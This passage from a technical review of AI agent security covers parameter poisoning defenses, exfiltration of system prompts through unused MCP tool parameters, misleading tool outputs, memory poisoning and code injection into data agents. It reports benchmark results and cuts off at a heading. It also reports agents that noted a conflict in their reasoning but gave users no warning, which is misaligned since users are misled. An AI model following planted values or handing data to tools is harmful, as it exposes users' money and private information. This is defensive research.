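where S is 1 if the passages support the fact, regardless of who wrote them, and Auth is 1 if A_T(r, f) = 1 for every source r in E. A parameter passes only if every fact behind it passes, and the call runs only if every parameter that matters to the task passes.

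The outsider's account number fails this test because the email supports it (S = 1) but has no authority over it (Auth = 0). A value can also fail because its source has authority over it but doesn't support it. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a proper source of addresses, but its entry for the legal team doesn't support the claim that this address is the manager's. A check of only the value's origin would miss this mistake. Such a check accepted all 50 cases that Ameur and colleagues built in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material.

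*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) proposed a related rule. Its system, AuthGraph, uses a planner that reads only the user's request and the list of tools. The planner decides in advance which tool's output may supply each important parameter. A flight code, for example, has to come from the flight search, so the agent can't book a flight using a code it found in a hotel listing. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the full system cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%. Without the parameter check, the rate was 18%, which suggests that this check catches many attacks that checks on tool choice miss.

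### AuthorityFlow's three stages

Wang and colleagues implemented their rule in a system called AuthorityFlow, which uses a second model, the auxiliary model, to check each tool call before it runs.

The first stage sets the authority relation. AuthorityFlow divides each tool output into passages that have a single origin. In a bank record, for instance, it would separate the account field, which the bank maintains, from a free-text note that a payee can write. It gives each passage a base trust level of high, low or unknown, and a claim of official status inside the passage can't raise that level. It then combines these levels with the user's request and the tool specification to fill in A_T. AuthorityFlow freezes the relation before it examines any proposed value, so the auxiliary model can't adjust the rules to justify a value it has already seen.

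In the second stage, AuthorityFlow traces each parameter back to the facts it depends on, and each fact back to the passages that support it. The recipient of the manager's transfer depends on which supplier sent the invoice and which account the directory lists for that supplier. Both facts matter because an email that misidentified the supplier could lead the assistant to a genuine directory record for the wrong company.

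The third stage applies the acceptance rule and blocks the call if any important parameter fails. Wang and colleagues also tested an optional repair step, which they call purification. It proposes a corrected value, which must pass the same check before the call can run.

### Results on FactAuthBench

To test the system, Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, an extension of AgentDojo with 144 cases in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each case has two versions with the same user request, but only one contains the attacker's text. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the agent executes. Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 93.06% of cases on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and in 57.64% on GPT-4o.

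The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B. Utility under attack is the share of the users' tasks that the agent completed when the attacker's text was present.

| Defense | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 86.81% | 2.78% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 92.36% | 25.69% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 86.11% | 44.44% |
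| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |
| CaMeL | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognize it as data. That probably does little here because the agent is supposed to use data from outside text. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 59.72% with spotlighting, slightly higher than with no defense. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked and looks for tool calls that happen anyway. A transfer with wrong values presumably escapes it because the agent wouldn't make any transfer without the user's request. DRIFT, which derives limits on parameters from the user's request, did better than both.

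CaMeL, which plans from the user's request and restricts where untrusted data can go, allowed one of the 144 attacks, while AuthorityFlow allowed 13. But CaMeL completed 63 of the 144 ordinary tasks, compared with 119 for AuthorityFlow and 130 without a defense. A firm that makes large payments might accept completing fewer tasks to block more attacks, but most users of a general assistant probably wouldn't.

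Without its repair step, AuthorityFlow loses its advantage over CaMeL under attack. Blocking a poisoned transfer protects the firm's money but leaves the invoice unpaid. The repair step raised utility under attack from 27% to 58% without letting more attacks through, so it seems worth including in any real deployment.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time. Attack success rose to 62.50% without the check on source authority and to 28.47% without the check that the evidence supports the value, so both parts of the acceptance rule help stop attacks. When authority no longer depended on the task, attack success stayed about the same, at 7.64%, but benign utility fell to 59.72%. Deciding authority task by task mainly keeps the system useful, since a fixed trust level for each source would also stop many attacks.

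The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for AuthorityFlow's 9.03% runs from about 5% to 15%. The undefended 93% also depends heavily on how the researchers designed the attacks. When Ameur and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 110 tasks where it could see a planted value, it put that value into a tool call only 17 times (15.5%). Sixteen of those 17 cases involved the same style of attack, which split the instruction and the value between two documents. Agents can clearly be vulnerable to parameter poisoning, but neither the 93% nor the 15.5% is a general rate.

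### Vague requests

The clarity of the authority relation depends on the user's request. "Pay the invoice from the paper supplier, using the account we have on file" leaves little doubt about which source determines the account number. A request like "Deal with this morning's email" leaves nearly everything open, so the auxiliary model has to guess what the manager wants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests and incomplete tool descriptions make the boundaries uncertain.

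Some users hand over authority on purpose. If the manager asks the assistant to do whatever the email says, then the request may allow the account number to come from the email. Wang, Li and Tian exclude this case from AuthGraph's protection because the user has chosen to trust the email. That limit is reasonable for a security rule, but it leaves the manager unprotected, even though they probably meant to delegate some routine work and not the choice of bank account.

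When a system can't verify a value, it can block the call or ask the user. Ameur and colleagues tested both approaches with IntentFlow, a system they built to check whether the user authorized each important value and where the value came from. In a test of 30 harmless requests involving network addresses, the strict version completed only 14 because it blocked addresses it couldn't match to the request. A version that referred unresolved cases to the user completed 28 and still let no attacks through. However, the researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly. Real users may make mistakes, especially if a confirmation box shows only a long account number, as Cursor's box showed only a phone number in the WhatsApp attack.

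Requiring every value in a tool call to appear in the user's request would remove the guesswork, but users often don't give exact values. Ameur and colleagues tried such a rule on 50 harmless tasks, and it rejected 16 because the user had referred to a person or an address by a familiar name.

### Errors by the auxiliary model

AuthorityFlow also works less well with a weaker auxiliary model, which lets more attacks through and blocks more legitimate calls. The main tests used Qwen3.6-27B in that role. Replacing it with GPT-4o, while keeping the same agent, raised attack success from 9.03% to 15.28% and lowered benign utility from 82.64% to 75.69%. With Llama 3.3 70B, attack success was 24.31% and benign utility was 62.50%.

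Wang and colleagues suggest that part of this decline comes from using different models for the agent and the checker, but their main results are evidence against that. With the default Qwen checker, AuthorityFlow cut attack success on the GPT-4o agent from 57.64% to 5.56%, a reduction of about 90%, the same as on the Qwen agent. The checker's quality probably matters more than whether it uses the same model as the agent.

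PACT has the same weakness. When Fan and colleagues gave it correct labels for every value, it made no mistakes on 17 test scenarios. When it had to infer the labels for 20 real MCP tools, it got 87.1% of parameter roles and 77.4% of origins right. If errors were independent, it would get all three origins right in a three-parameter transfer only about 46% of the time (0.774³). PACT uses the more cautious label when the correct one is uncertain, so many of these errors block legitimate calls instead of allowing attacks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack but completed only 46% of ordinary tasks, compared with 31% for CaMeL and 60% without a defense.

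The benchmark gave IntentFlow the correct user intent and parameter roles and flagged which documents contained injected text, so the headline results don't show how well it works without that information. When Ameur and colleagues had the software infer the roles on tools from six outside suppliers, it missed about a quarter of the parameters that needed strict checks.

### Attacks designed for the check

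The most important gap in the evidence is that Wang and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on AuthorityFlow, so its 9% was measured against attackers who weren't trying to get past it. The auxiliary model could be misled by the attacker's text, which it has to read to judge whether the text supports a value. The passages are also among the inputs that AuthorityFlow uses to build the authority relation, so an attacker's text could influence the relation before it is frozen. Wang and colleagues say that injected content can't tamper with the frozen relation, but freezing it doesn't remove any earlier influence.

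Kekatos and colleagues show that a simpler check can easily fail. They replayed recorded AgentDojo runs and flagged any transfer to a payee that hadn't appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with flagging transfers in general, this reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell from 79% to 70%. They then added one line of text that looked like an account record and named the attacker's account. With that line added, the check accepted the payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged.

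The check had relied on the line's format without verifying its origin. Kekatos and colleagues fixed it by accepting a payee only if the name or number appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This reduced the evasion rate to zero and left detection and false alarms unchanged. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the check. Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge the same limit in AuthGraph, which would accept a false flight code if an attacker had tampered with the flight search.

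Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow against adaptive attacks, and 4 of 42 succeeded. They had designed the system with those types of attack in mind, so the result is probably optimistic. All four successful attacks put the attacker's text into a field meant for content, such as the body of an email. In the main test, 12% of 200 attacks succeeded, all through the same weakness. IntentFlow blocked every attempt to change a recipient, file path or other destination, but an attacker could still get a phishing message sent to the correct person.

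### Parameters that leak data

An accurate parameter value can also cause harm. Whoever supplies a tool chooses its parameters, and models tend to fill in all of them, so an attacker can add a parameter for information the tool doesn't need. In Zhang and colleagues' MCP Security Bench, that information was only the model's name, but the same method can extract much more.

Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, demonstrated this for the security company HiddenLayer with a tool that adds two numbers but has extra parameters the addition doesn't use. Claude's desktop app, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, filled those parameters with the conversation so far, the system prompt, and the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to other suppliers' tools. The tool could send all this to an outside server. The agent's action looked normal because the user had asked for a sum and the agent had called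 a tool that adds.

The problem extends beyond MCP and Claude. Two weeks later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, extracted system prompts and other sensitive information in tests that covered GPT-4o, o4-mini, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and the ChatGPT and Cursor apps. These were demonstrations, and Pearcy notes that the app's response varied between attempts.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) measured the leakage on 200 simulated users, each with one malicious tool installed alongside three to five harmless ones. When the malicious tool was designed to collect the user's prompt, the agent chose it for 92% of users and passed on a nearly exact copy, with an average similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is identical. For conversation histories, the agent chose the tool 89% of the time, and the similarity was 0.85. For the list of installed tools, the agent chose the malicious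 tool 86% of the time and revealed 65% of the names on average. The 65% covers only users for whom the agent chose the tool, so about 56% of the names leaked overall (0.86 × 0.65).

The researchers also adapted ToolHijacker, the attack that gets an agent to select a malicious tool, but did not add the goal of collecting data. The agent still passed the tool text with a similarity of 0.74 to the user's prompt. A tool may therefore receive much of what a user asked just because the agent calls it.

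Restricting a tool's access to files doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent itself hands over the data. Pearcy recommends that client software refuse to run tools with unused parameters. That would stop the addition tool, but a client often can't inspect code on someone else's server, and a dishonest supplier could make some trivial use of each parameter. Zhang and colleagues point out that blocking the extra value can make the call fail, because the tool may require it. They suggest checking whether a parameter fits the task and cleaning its value before sending it.

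AuthorityFlow's acceptance rule wasn't designed for this problem. A copied conversation is accurate and comes from the conversation itself, so it could pass both parts of the rule. Preventing the leak requires separately deciding whether the tool should receive the information. In the invoice example, a transfer tool needs a recipient, an amount and a reference, but not the manager's other emails.

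## False observations that contain no instruction

Every check on a parameter value has to treat some source as correct. In the invoice example, that source is the payee directory. If the directory returns a false account number, the assistant will copy the number into the transfer and every check will pass.

A misleading observation is a tool return that contains false information but no instruction to the agent. An injected email contains a request the user didn't make, so a filter can search for the request and developers can train a model to ignore it. These defenses don't apply to a false account number in a directory, because it contains no request. The agent is also supposed to use what the directory returns, since an agent that distrusted every lookup couldn't make payments.

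The false information may come from an attacker or from an ordinary fault, such as an outdated record or a software bug. Much of the evidence comes from tests of faulty tools, with no attacker. These tests are informative about attacks too, because the agent reads the same text in either case. But an attacker, unlike a random fault, can choose the most damaging fact to falsify. Some of the tests also assume control over everything a tool returns, which few attackers have.

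### Worse than no evidence

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that has an unreliable tool with one that gets no evidence. The study has no attacker. The researchers kept the agent's loop, prompt, possible actions and settings the same and changed only the observations. A search returned the evidence the agent had asked for, no evidence, or text from the wrong page.

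The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer:

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the agent's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the agent's answer. The researchers also tested fact-checking and, in a small pilot, school math with a calculator.

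| Task | Model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Math with a calculator (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

In every case, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with no evidence. GPT-4o gained 13 points from true evidence and lost 50 from misleading evidence. If it met only misleading evidence on some share of its tasks and only true evidence on the rest, searching would stop being worthwhile when that share reached about 21%. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is about 56%, because it answers fewer questions correctly without evidence and so misleading evidence can lower its score less.

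The search test probably overstates how readily these agents believe false statements. The misleading text was real Wikipedia text about the wrong subject, so it usually didn't state a false answer. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, which suggests that it kept looking for evidence it didn't find. The calculator test is better at measuring misplaced trust because the tool returned wrong numbers, typically off by about 10%. However, that test covered only 100 problems and one small model.

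When only the first search was misleading and later evidence was true, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, recovering about 86% of the points it had lost under constant misleading evidence. In another of the study's tests, however, corrupting only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen, while GPT-4o was much less affected. Zhang and colleagues scored the two tests differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Both tests are consistent with the claim that GPT-4o can tolerate one bad result but not repeated ones.

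### How often agents adopt a false result

The models in that study are now old. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, most of them newer, again with a faulty tool and no attacker. The agents answered factual questions using web search, summarized papers and novels using a sub-agent (a second model that reads a document and reports back), and solved arithmetic problems using a code executor. The researchers changed only the part of each tool's output that affected the answer.

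They measured two rates. The adoption rate is how often the false content ends up in the agent's final answer, given that a tool returned it:

Adoption = P(false content in answer | tool returned it)

A high adoption rate doesn't by itself show too much trust, because tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know. The override rate therefore counts only questions that the model can answer correctly without the tool, which it had to do in at least two of three tries:

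Override = P(false content in answer | tool returned it, and model is correct without the tool)

The table gives the averages for plausible errors, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

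Agents also adopted less plausible errors. When search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor's name, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time. When arithmetic results were wrong by more than a factor of two, agents adopted them 24.5% of the time.

Models differed most on arithmetic. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without a tool but adopted 60.4% of the plausible errors its code executor returned. Muse Glimmer 30B, which was about as accurate without the tool, adopted only 4.9%, so models don't inevitably defer to a faulty code executor. But in web search, even the most resistant of the 14 models adopted 41% of the plausible errors.

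The researchers also ran four larger models on 90 of the search questions. Adoption rates were 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Override rates ranged from 33% to 40%. With so few questions, each adoption rate could be off by 10 points or more, so these results can't be used to rank the four models.

In the search test, an editing program put the same false answer into the relevant results and excluded any result that still contained the true one. An agent that searched again therefore found more sources that repeated the error. Changing an answer is reasonable under those conditions, particularly about who currently holds an office, but it is harder to defend for facts that never change. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered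 results.

The study's highest rate needs similar caution. Agents adopted 94.7% of false claims when answering questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. If they had rejected its report, they would have had to guess among four options.

It's unclear whether more capable models are safer. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite for agents that consult a graph neural network, a model trained to classify items from the links between them. Their agents copied the network's output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. Longer reasoning, which helps models resist injected instructions, also helped somewhat against false observations. In web search, the larger Qwen3 model adopted 57.7% of plausible errors with thinking on and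 75.7% with it off.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

Some agents noticed a problem but still reported the false result. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning in runs where an agent adopted a plausible error from the code executor. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and wrote down the correct value in 73%. None of its final answers warned the user.

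The 73% is more striking than the 88%, which is somewhat inflated because it includes remarks about matters such as rounding and formatting. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4% of such runs, but OpenAI releases just summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit doubts. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error from search or code included a warning, and Muse Glimmer wrote two-thirds of those warnings.

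The doubts also seem to be reflected in the models' internal activations. In three open models, a simple classifier that read these activations after the first code result distinguished true results from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. These models apparently had the information they needed to reject the false number.

Part of the explanation may be that the prompt for the arithmetic problems told agents to use the code executor, so some may have treated the task as reporting whatever it printed. When the researchers presented the same false outputs to six models as information from the user, adoption dropped from 40.2% to 1.8%. The change of source may not account for the whole drop, because the two set-ups also differed in whether the agent could call the tool. For search results, the same change made almost no difference (75.4% and 77.4%).

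An agent's expressed doubt is a poor predictor of whether it will act on that doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail in runs where it hedged more after its first search.

### Attackers who control what the agent finds

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who can alter what tools return but can't see or change the agent's prompt or the model's weights. Their test system, POTEMKIN, sits between the agent and its tools and modifies the results before they reach the agent. They did more than 11,000 runs, mainly on five models from 2024.

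In one group of tests, the agent had to judge whether a claim was true from ten retrieved passages, some of which were false passages written by the attacker. Excluding cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict, 7.9% of its verdicts were wrong without an attack, 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what the agent reads, and gains little by adding more than three passages.

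Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more often (54.8%) than formal, citation-heavy ones (42.4%) or rumors (36.9%). Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious, but with only ten errors compared with five across all five models, the difference may be due to chance.

The other group of tests used navigation traps. The researchers added fake papers to a real academic citation network, with references that led in a circle or to a dead end. The trap works if the agent keeps following references until it has wasted its ten tool calls, even if it believes nothing in the papers.

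| Model | Wrong verdicts, half the passages false | Runs that entered a trap | Runs with real tool use | Entered a trap, of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |

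Llama 3 barely used its tools, which makes it look by far the safest in the third column. Only eight of its runs met the researchers' standard for real tool use, which was opening a paper and following at least one reference, and seven of those eight entered a trap. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as untested. In Rashidi's injection study, Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly avoided some attacks by answering without opening the calendar.

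The paper's main conclusion is that resisting false content and resisting traps are separate abilities, and that an agent with more of one often has less of the other. This trade-off is poorly supported, because among runs with real tool use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to both attacks and Llama 3 was the second most resistant to both. The better evidence for separate abilities is that a statistical model trained to predict success in one kind of attack did little better than chance on the other.

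"Trap" is also a strong word for what happened in many runs. More than half of GPT-4o's trap entries came from runs that never met the standard for real tool use, so an agent could count as trapped after opening a single fake paper. Agents that entered a trap returned to its first paper only about 0.5 times on average, far from the infinite loops described in the paper's summary. But they did waste effort. Excluding Llama 3, 45% to 73% of the papers they retrieved were fake.

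Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached wrong verdicts from false content 42.5% of the time on average, down from 58.4% for the older group. They entered 72.7% of the traps on average. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still entered more than half of the traps but spent less than 20% of their steps in them, so the best newer models seem to get out sooner.

### A tool that behaves until the last call

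An attacker who supplies a tool can also let it work normally until the agent relies on it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-BENCH, a 1,970-episode benchmark for this attack. In each episode, the agent tries an unfamiliar tool three times and then prepares a final call with real consequences, such as exporting a shared document. The malicious tool does harm only if that call meets a hidden condition, for example that a safeguard such as change tracking is off. In matched harmless episodes, the safeguard is on.

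Pinning the tool's description would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, but it doesn't help here because the description never changes. The danger comes from combining a particular tool with a particular call.

TRUST-BENCH measures how well a defense decides whether to allow the final call, not how often agents are deceived. GPT-5.4, asked to judge the episodes without special training, allowed 22% of the malicious calls and blocked 80% of the harmless ones. The researchers' defense, VISTA-Guard, is a model trained on a structured summary of the three trials and the final call. Its best version allowed 4.2% of malicious calls and blocked 5.0% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard allowed 2.4% of malicious calls but blocked 25.5% of harmless ones.

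VISTA-Guard needed the record of the trials to avoid blocking most harmless calls. A version given only the final call blocked 89% of them, compared with 19% for the same model given the full summary.

That dependence is also the main weakness of the defense. In the paper's worked example, two of the three trials reported that a checksum, a number used to detect changes in data, no longer matched, so there was already evidence that the tool was malicious. A tool that behaved correctly until the final call would leave no such evidence, and VISTA-Guard would have little information to judge it by. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that longer interactions and attackers who adapt to the defense remain untested.

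### False claims stored in memory

A false observation usually leaves the agent's input when the task ends. But many agents save notes for later use, and a note based on a false observation can return in another task as a new observation. The note then looks like the result of a lookup, although nobody has checked it.

An attacker may write to an agent's memory directly, as AgentPoison (2024) assumed, or get the agent to save a harmful record through ordinary queries, as a query-only attack did in 2025. Anyone who can talk to the agent can use the second method if several users share its memory.

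*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) describes an agent that stores a single unverified claim, that routine cleanup means clearing the entire workspace, and later condenses it into a general lesson about how to do cleanups. In a new session, a user asks the agent to delete only temporary files and keep the project files. The agent retrieves the lesson and deletes files it should have kept. A stored lesson like this falls between a false fact and an instruction, because it describes how to act without asking for any particular action.

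The researchers tested three memory attacks on three sets of agent tasks. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 45% to 72% of runs. PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, worked fairly well against memories that openly override the agent's behavior, lowering the success rate on one set of tasks from 53.8% to 19.7%. Against a subtler attack on the same tasks, it lowered the rate only from 57.4% to 50.3%. A smaller drop is to be expected if the subtler memories contain little that looks like a command.

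ExpGuard estimates what a memory will cause the agent to do. To create training data, the researchers restored an agent to the point just before it used a memory, then ran the task twice, once with the original memory and once with the memory's guidance neutralized. If the attack succeeded only with the original, they labeled that memory as risky for that task. A model trained on these labels scores each memory when the agent retrieves it, using the memory's text, the events it came from and the current task. Another model rewrites any memory that scores too high, and ExpGuard withholds it if rewriting doesn't lower the score enough.

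This reduced attack success to between 9% and 27%, and the agents completed far more of their legitimate tasks than they did undefended. The scoring is still imprecise. At a setting that flags 10% of harmless memories, it caught 69% to 76% of risky ones. In the test set with the lowest share of risky memories, about 7%, that means roughly two false alarms for every correct one. A false alarm usually does less harm here than in a system that blocks actions, because ExpGuard first tries to repair the memory.

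*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, with no attacker, that tested whether a stored claim gains credibility when a tool returns it. Claude Opus 5 had to give the color code assigned to an item or abstain. When a tool returned a record containing a false code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the false code appeared in the model's own earlier message instead, the model never gave it in 46 scorable trials.

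In Bronder's next test, the prompt this time told the model in advance to inspect two records, one from a tool and one in plain text. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did. This suggests that the earlier result may have depended on whether the prompt presented the record as evidence for the task, rather than on whether the record came from a tool. Many memory systems present their notes as evidence in this way.

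### Prompts and labels

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools may be wrong. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models. The table shows how often the agents adopted plausible errors and, in parentheses, how accurate they were when the tool was right.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
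| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report any conflict to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Asking agents to verify results offers the best balance, since it lowers adoption of false results with all three tools and barely reduces accuracy. Asking them to compare results with prior knowledge works better for search and sub-agents, but also leads them to reject some correct results. None of the instructions comes close to solving the problem. Training did no better, and the most effective method the researchers tried lowered adoption in search by at most 4.7 points.

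Reliability labels had a similarly small effect. Search results labeled "Low" had an average adoption rate of 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% for no label. Naming the source also made little difference, with rates of 72.4% for Wikipedia and 71.1% for X. A label helps only if its writer is trustworthy, because an attacker who controls the tool would choose "High".

In Bronder's experiment, wrapping the record in extra fields, one of which marked it as unchecked, did not change the number of false answers (15 of 24) but cut correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The wrapper changed several things at once, so the label itself may not have caused the drop.

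### Checks need a different source

A check can correct an error only if it turns up better evidence. Tao and Yin (2026) tested this in *When Tools Silently Lie* with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. A program alters what the tool returns, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store, but leaves the original table intact. Tao and Yin call these errors "poisoning", but the benchmark mainly represents an unreliable tool. Such errors lowered the success rate of GPT agents by 26 to 39 percentage points.

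When only the first result was false, a second attempt usually fixed the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of tasks with one attempt, and in all of them when it started over and the researchers used its second answer. When the model was instead given its first answer and asked to verify it, it succeeded in 90% of tasks, or 97% with a detailed checklist. The 90% is probably too low, because human reviewers of a smaller sample accepted several answers that the automatic scorer had rejected. Still, explicit verification showed no clear advantage over a plain retry, which roughly doubled the time per task.

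Retries work less well if the tool keeps returning false results. In 101 of 1,572 runs with repeated errors, agents checked a result and still adopted a false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check also returned false information. The other 23 runs each included at least one unaltered check, but the scorer could find the correct answer in the evidence for only one run. Most of these agents were therefore misled by further false results rather than ignoring correct evidence.

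A more controlled test, on 24 tasks with public data, supported the same conclusion. Agents that had started from false evidence recovered in 95 of 96 second attempts when the new evidence was true, and in none of 96 when it was false. This helps explain why the instruction to verify had so little effect in the study by Yang and colleagues, where repeated searches and calculations returned the same error.

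In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable checking tool as an independent source. In 96 trials with a false record, the model called the tool every time and gave no false answers. The prompt also differed from the one in the other tests, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the result agrees with Tao and Yin's.

The sources must actually be independent. Suppose the payee directory and the firm's payment history are each wrong about a supplier 1% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 0.01% of cases. If both read from the same database, both will still be wrong in 1% of cases, and their agreement adds no evidence that they are right.

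Detecting a false result also doesn't supply the true one. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the misleading results, but the agent improved only modestly because it then had to answer from memory. On Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 2.9 without evidence, the filter made the agent perform worse. An invoice assistant can't answer from memory, because a model can't know a supplier's account number from training. If the directory and the payment history disagree, the assistant should leave the invoice unpaid and ask the manager.

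## Program-aided methods and the running of generated code

In most tool calls, the tool's function limits the harm a wrong value can cause. A transfer tool may pay the wrong account, but it can't read the firm's files or change its software. An interpreter has far fewer limits because its input is an entire program, which can do anything the interpreter's permissions allow. An outsider who influences that program may be able to falsify the agent's answer, and may also be able to damage or take over the machine that runs the code.

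### From a question to a running program

In a program-aided method, the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing it. They noted that an application could also run a program in pieces and return each result to the model.

In a public application, the person typing the question may be the attacker. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report for industry and public authorities, describes a website that solves math problems by having a model write code. An attacker enters text that leads the model to write a program that encrypts a connected database or reveals its contents. This is a direct injection attack against the website's operator.

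An attacker can also plant text in data that someone else will ask an agent to analyze. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious code hidden in configuration values, file paths and free-text notes. When the agent reads the data to answer an ordinary question, the model copies the planted code into the next program it writes.

Sometimes the model supplies only a parameter value, and the software around it inserts that value into a line of code and runs the line. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, did this with values as simple as the name of a city.

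### Wrong results and unwanted access

In the notation used earlier, the tool fₜ is the interpreter and the value vₜ is the program. Let M be the state of the machine and everything it can reach. Running the program produces an observation and a new state:

(oₜ, M′) = Run(vₜ, M)

The program can do harm through oₜ, by returning a wrong result, or through M′, by changing or exposing something it shouldn't. Suppose the supplier's invoice is for $1,240, but an outsider has added a false statement that the price excludes a 20% tax. The assistant writes a program that multiplies 1,240 by 1.2, and the interpreter correctly computes $1,488. The firm overpays by $248, although its computer is unharmed. Another program might compute the right total but also copy the firm's mailbox to an outside server. Catching both programs requires checking the answer as well as looking for break-ins.

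In their study of data agents, Wang and colleagues distinguish "hijack" attacks, which cause unauthorized actions, from "mislead" attacks, which cause wrong results, and from attacks that waste resources. They ran 3,075 tests on six data-analysis systems, including two commercial services, and could exploit each system through at least five of eight weaknesses. The most prominent weakness was that agents had no rule for choosing between conflicting sources, which lets an attacker cause wrong results without breaking in. In one example, a planted file contains a false rule that raises all revenue by half, and the agent follows it instead of the database's own notes.

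One of the six systems, DataInterpreter, looked safer than the rest. The researchers attribute this to its limited abilities, since it often failed to connect a task to the database and so did not reach the planted text.

Wrong programs are also common without an attacker. Chen and colleagues examined 198 questions about financial reports that their program-of-thoughts method got wrong. In 47% of them, the program used wrong values with sound logic, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. (The other 5% were probably correct answers that the scoring had rejected.) *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program as written, so it doesn't catch mistakes made in translating a problem into code. A faulty interpreter can also add errors of its own, as in the tests of corrupted code executors.

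### PALChain

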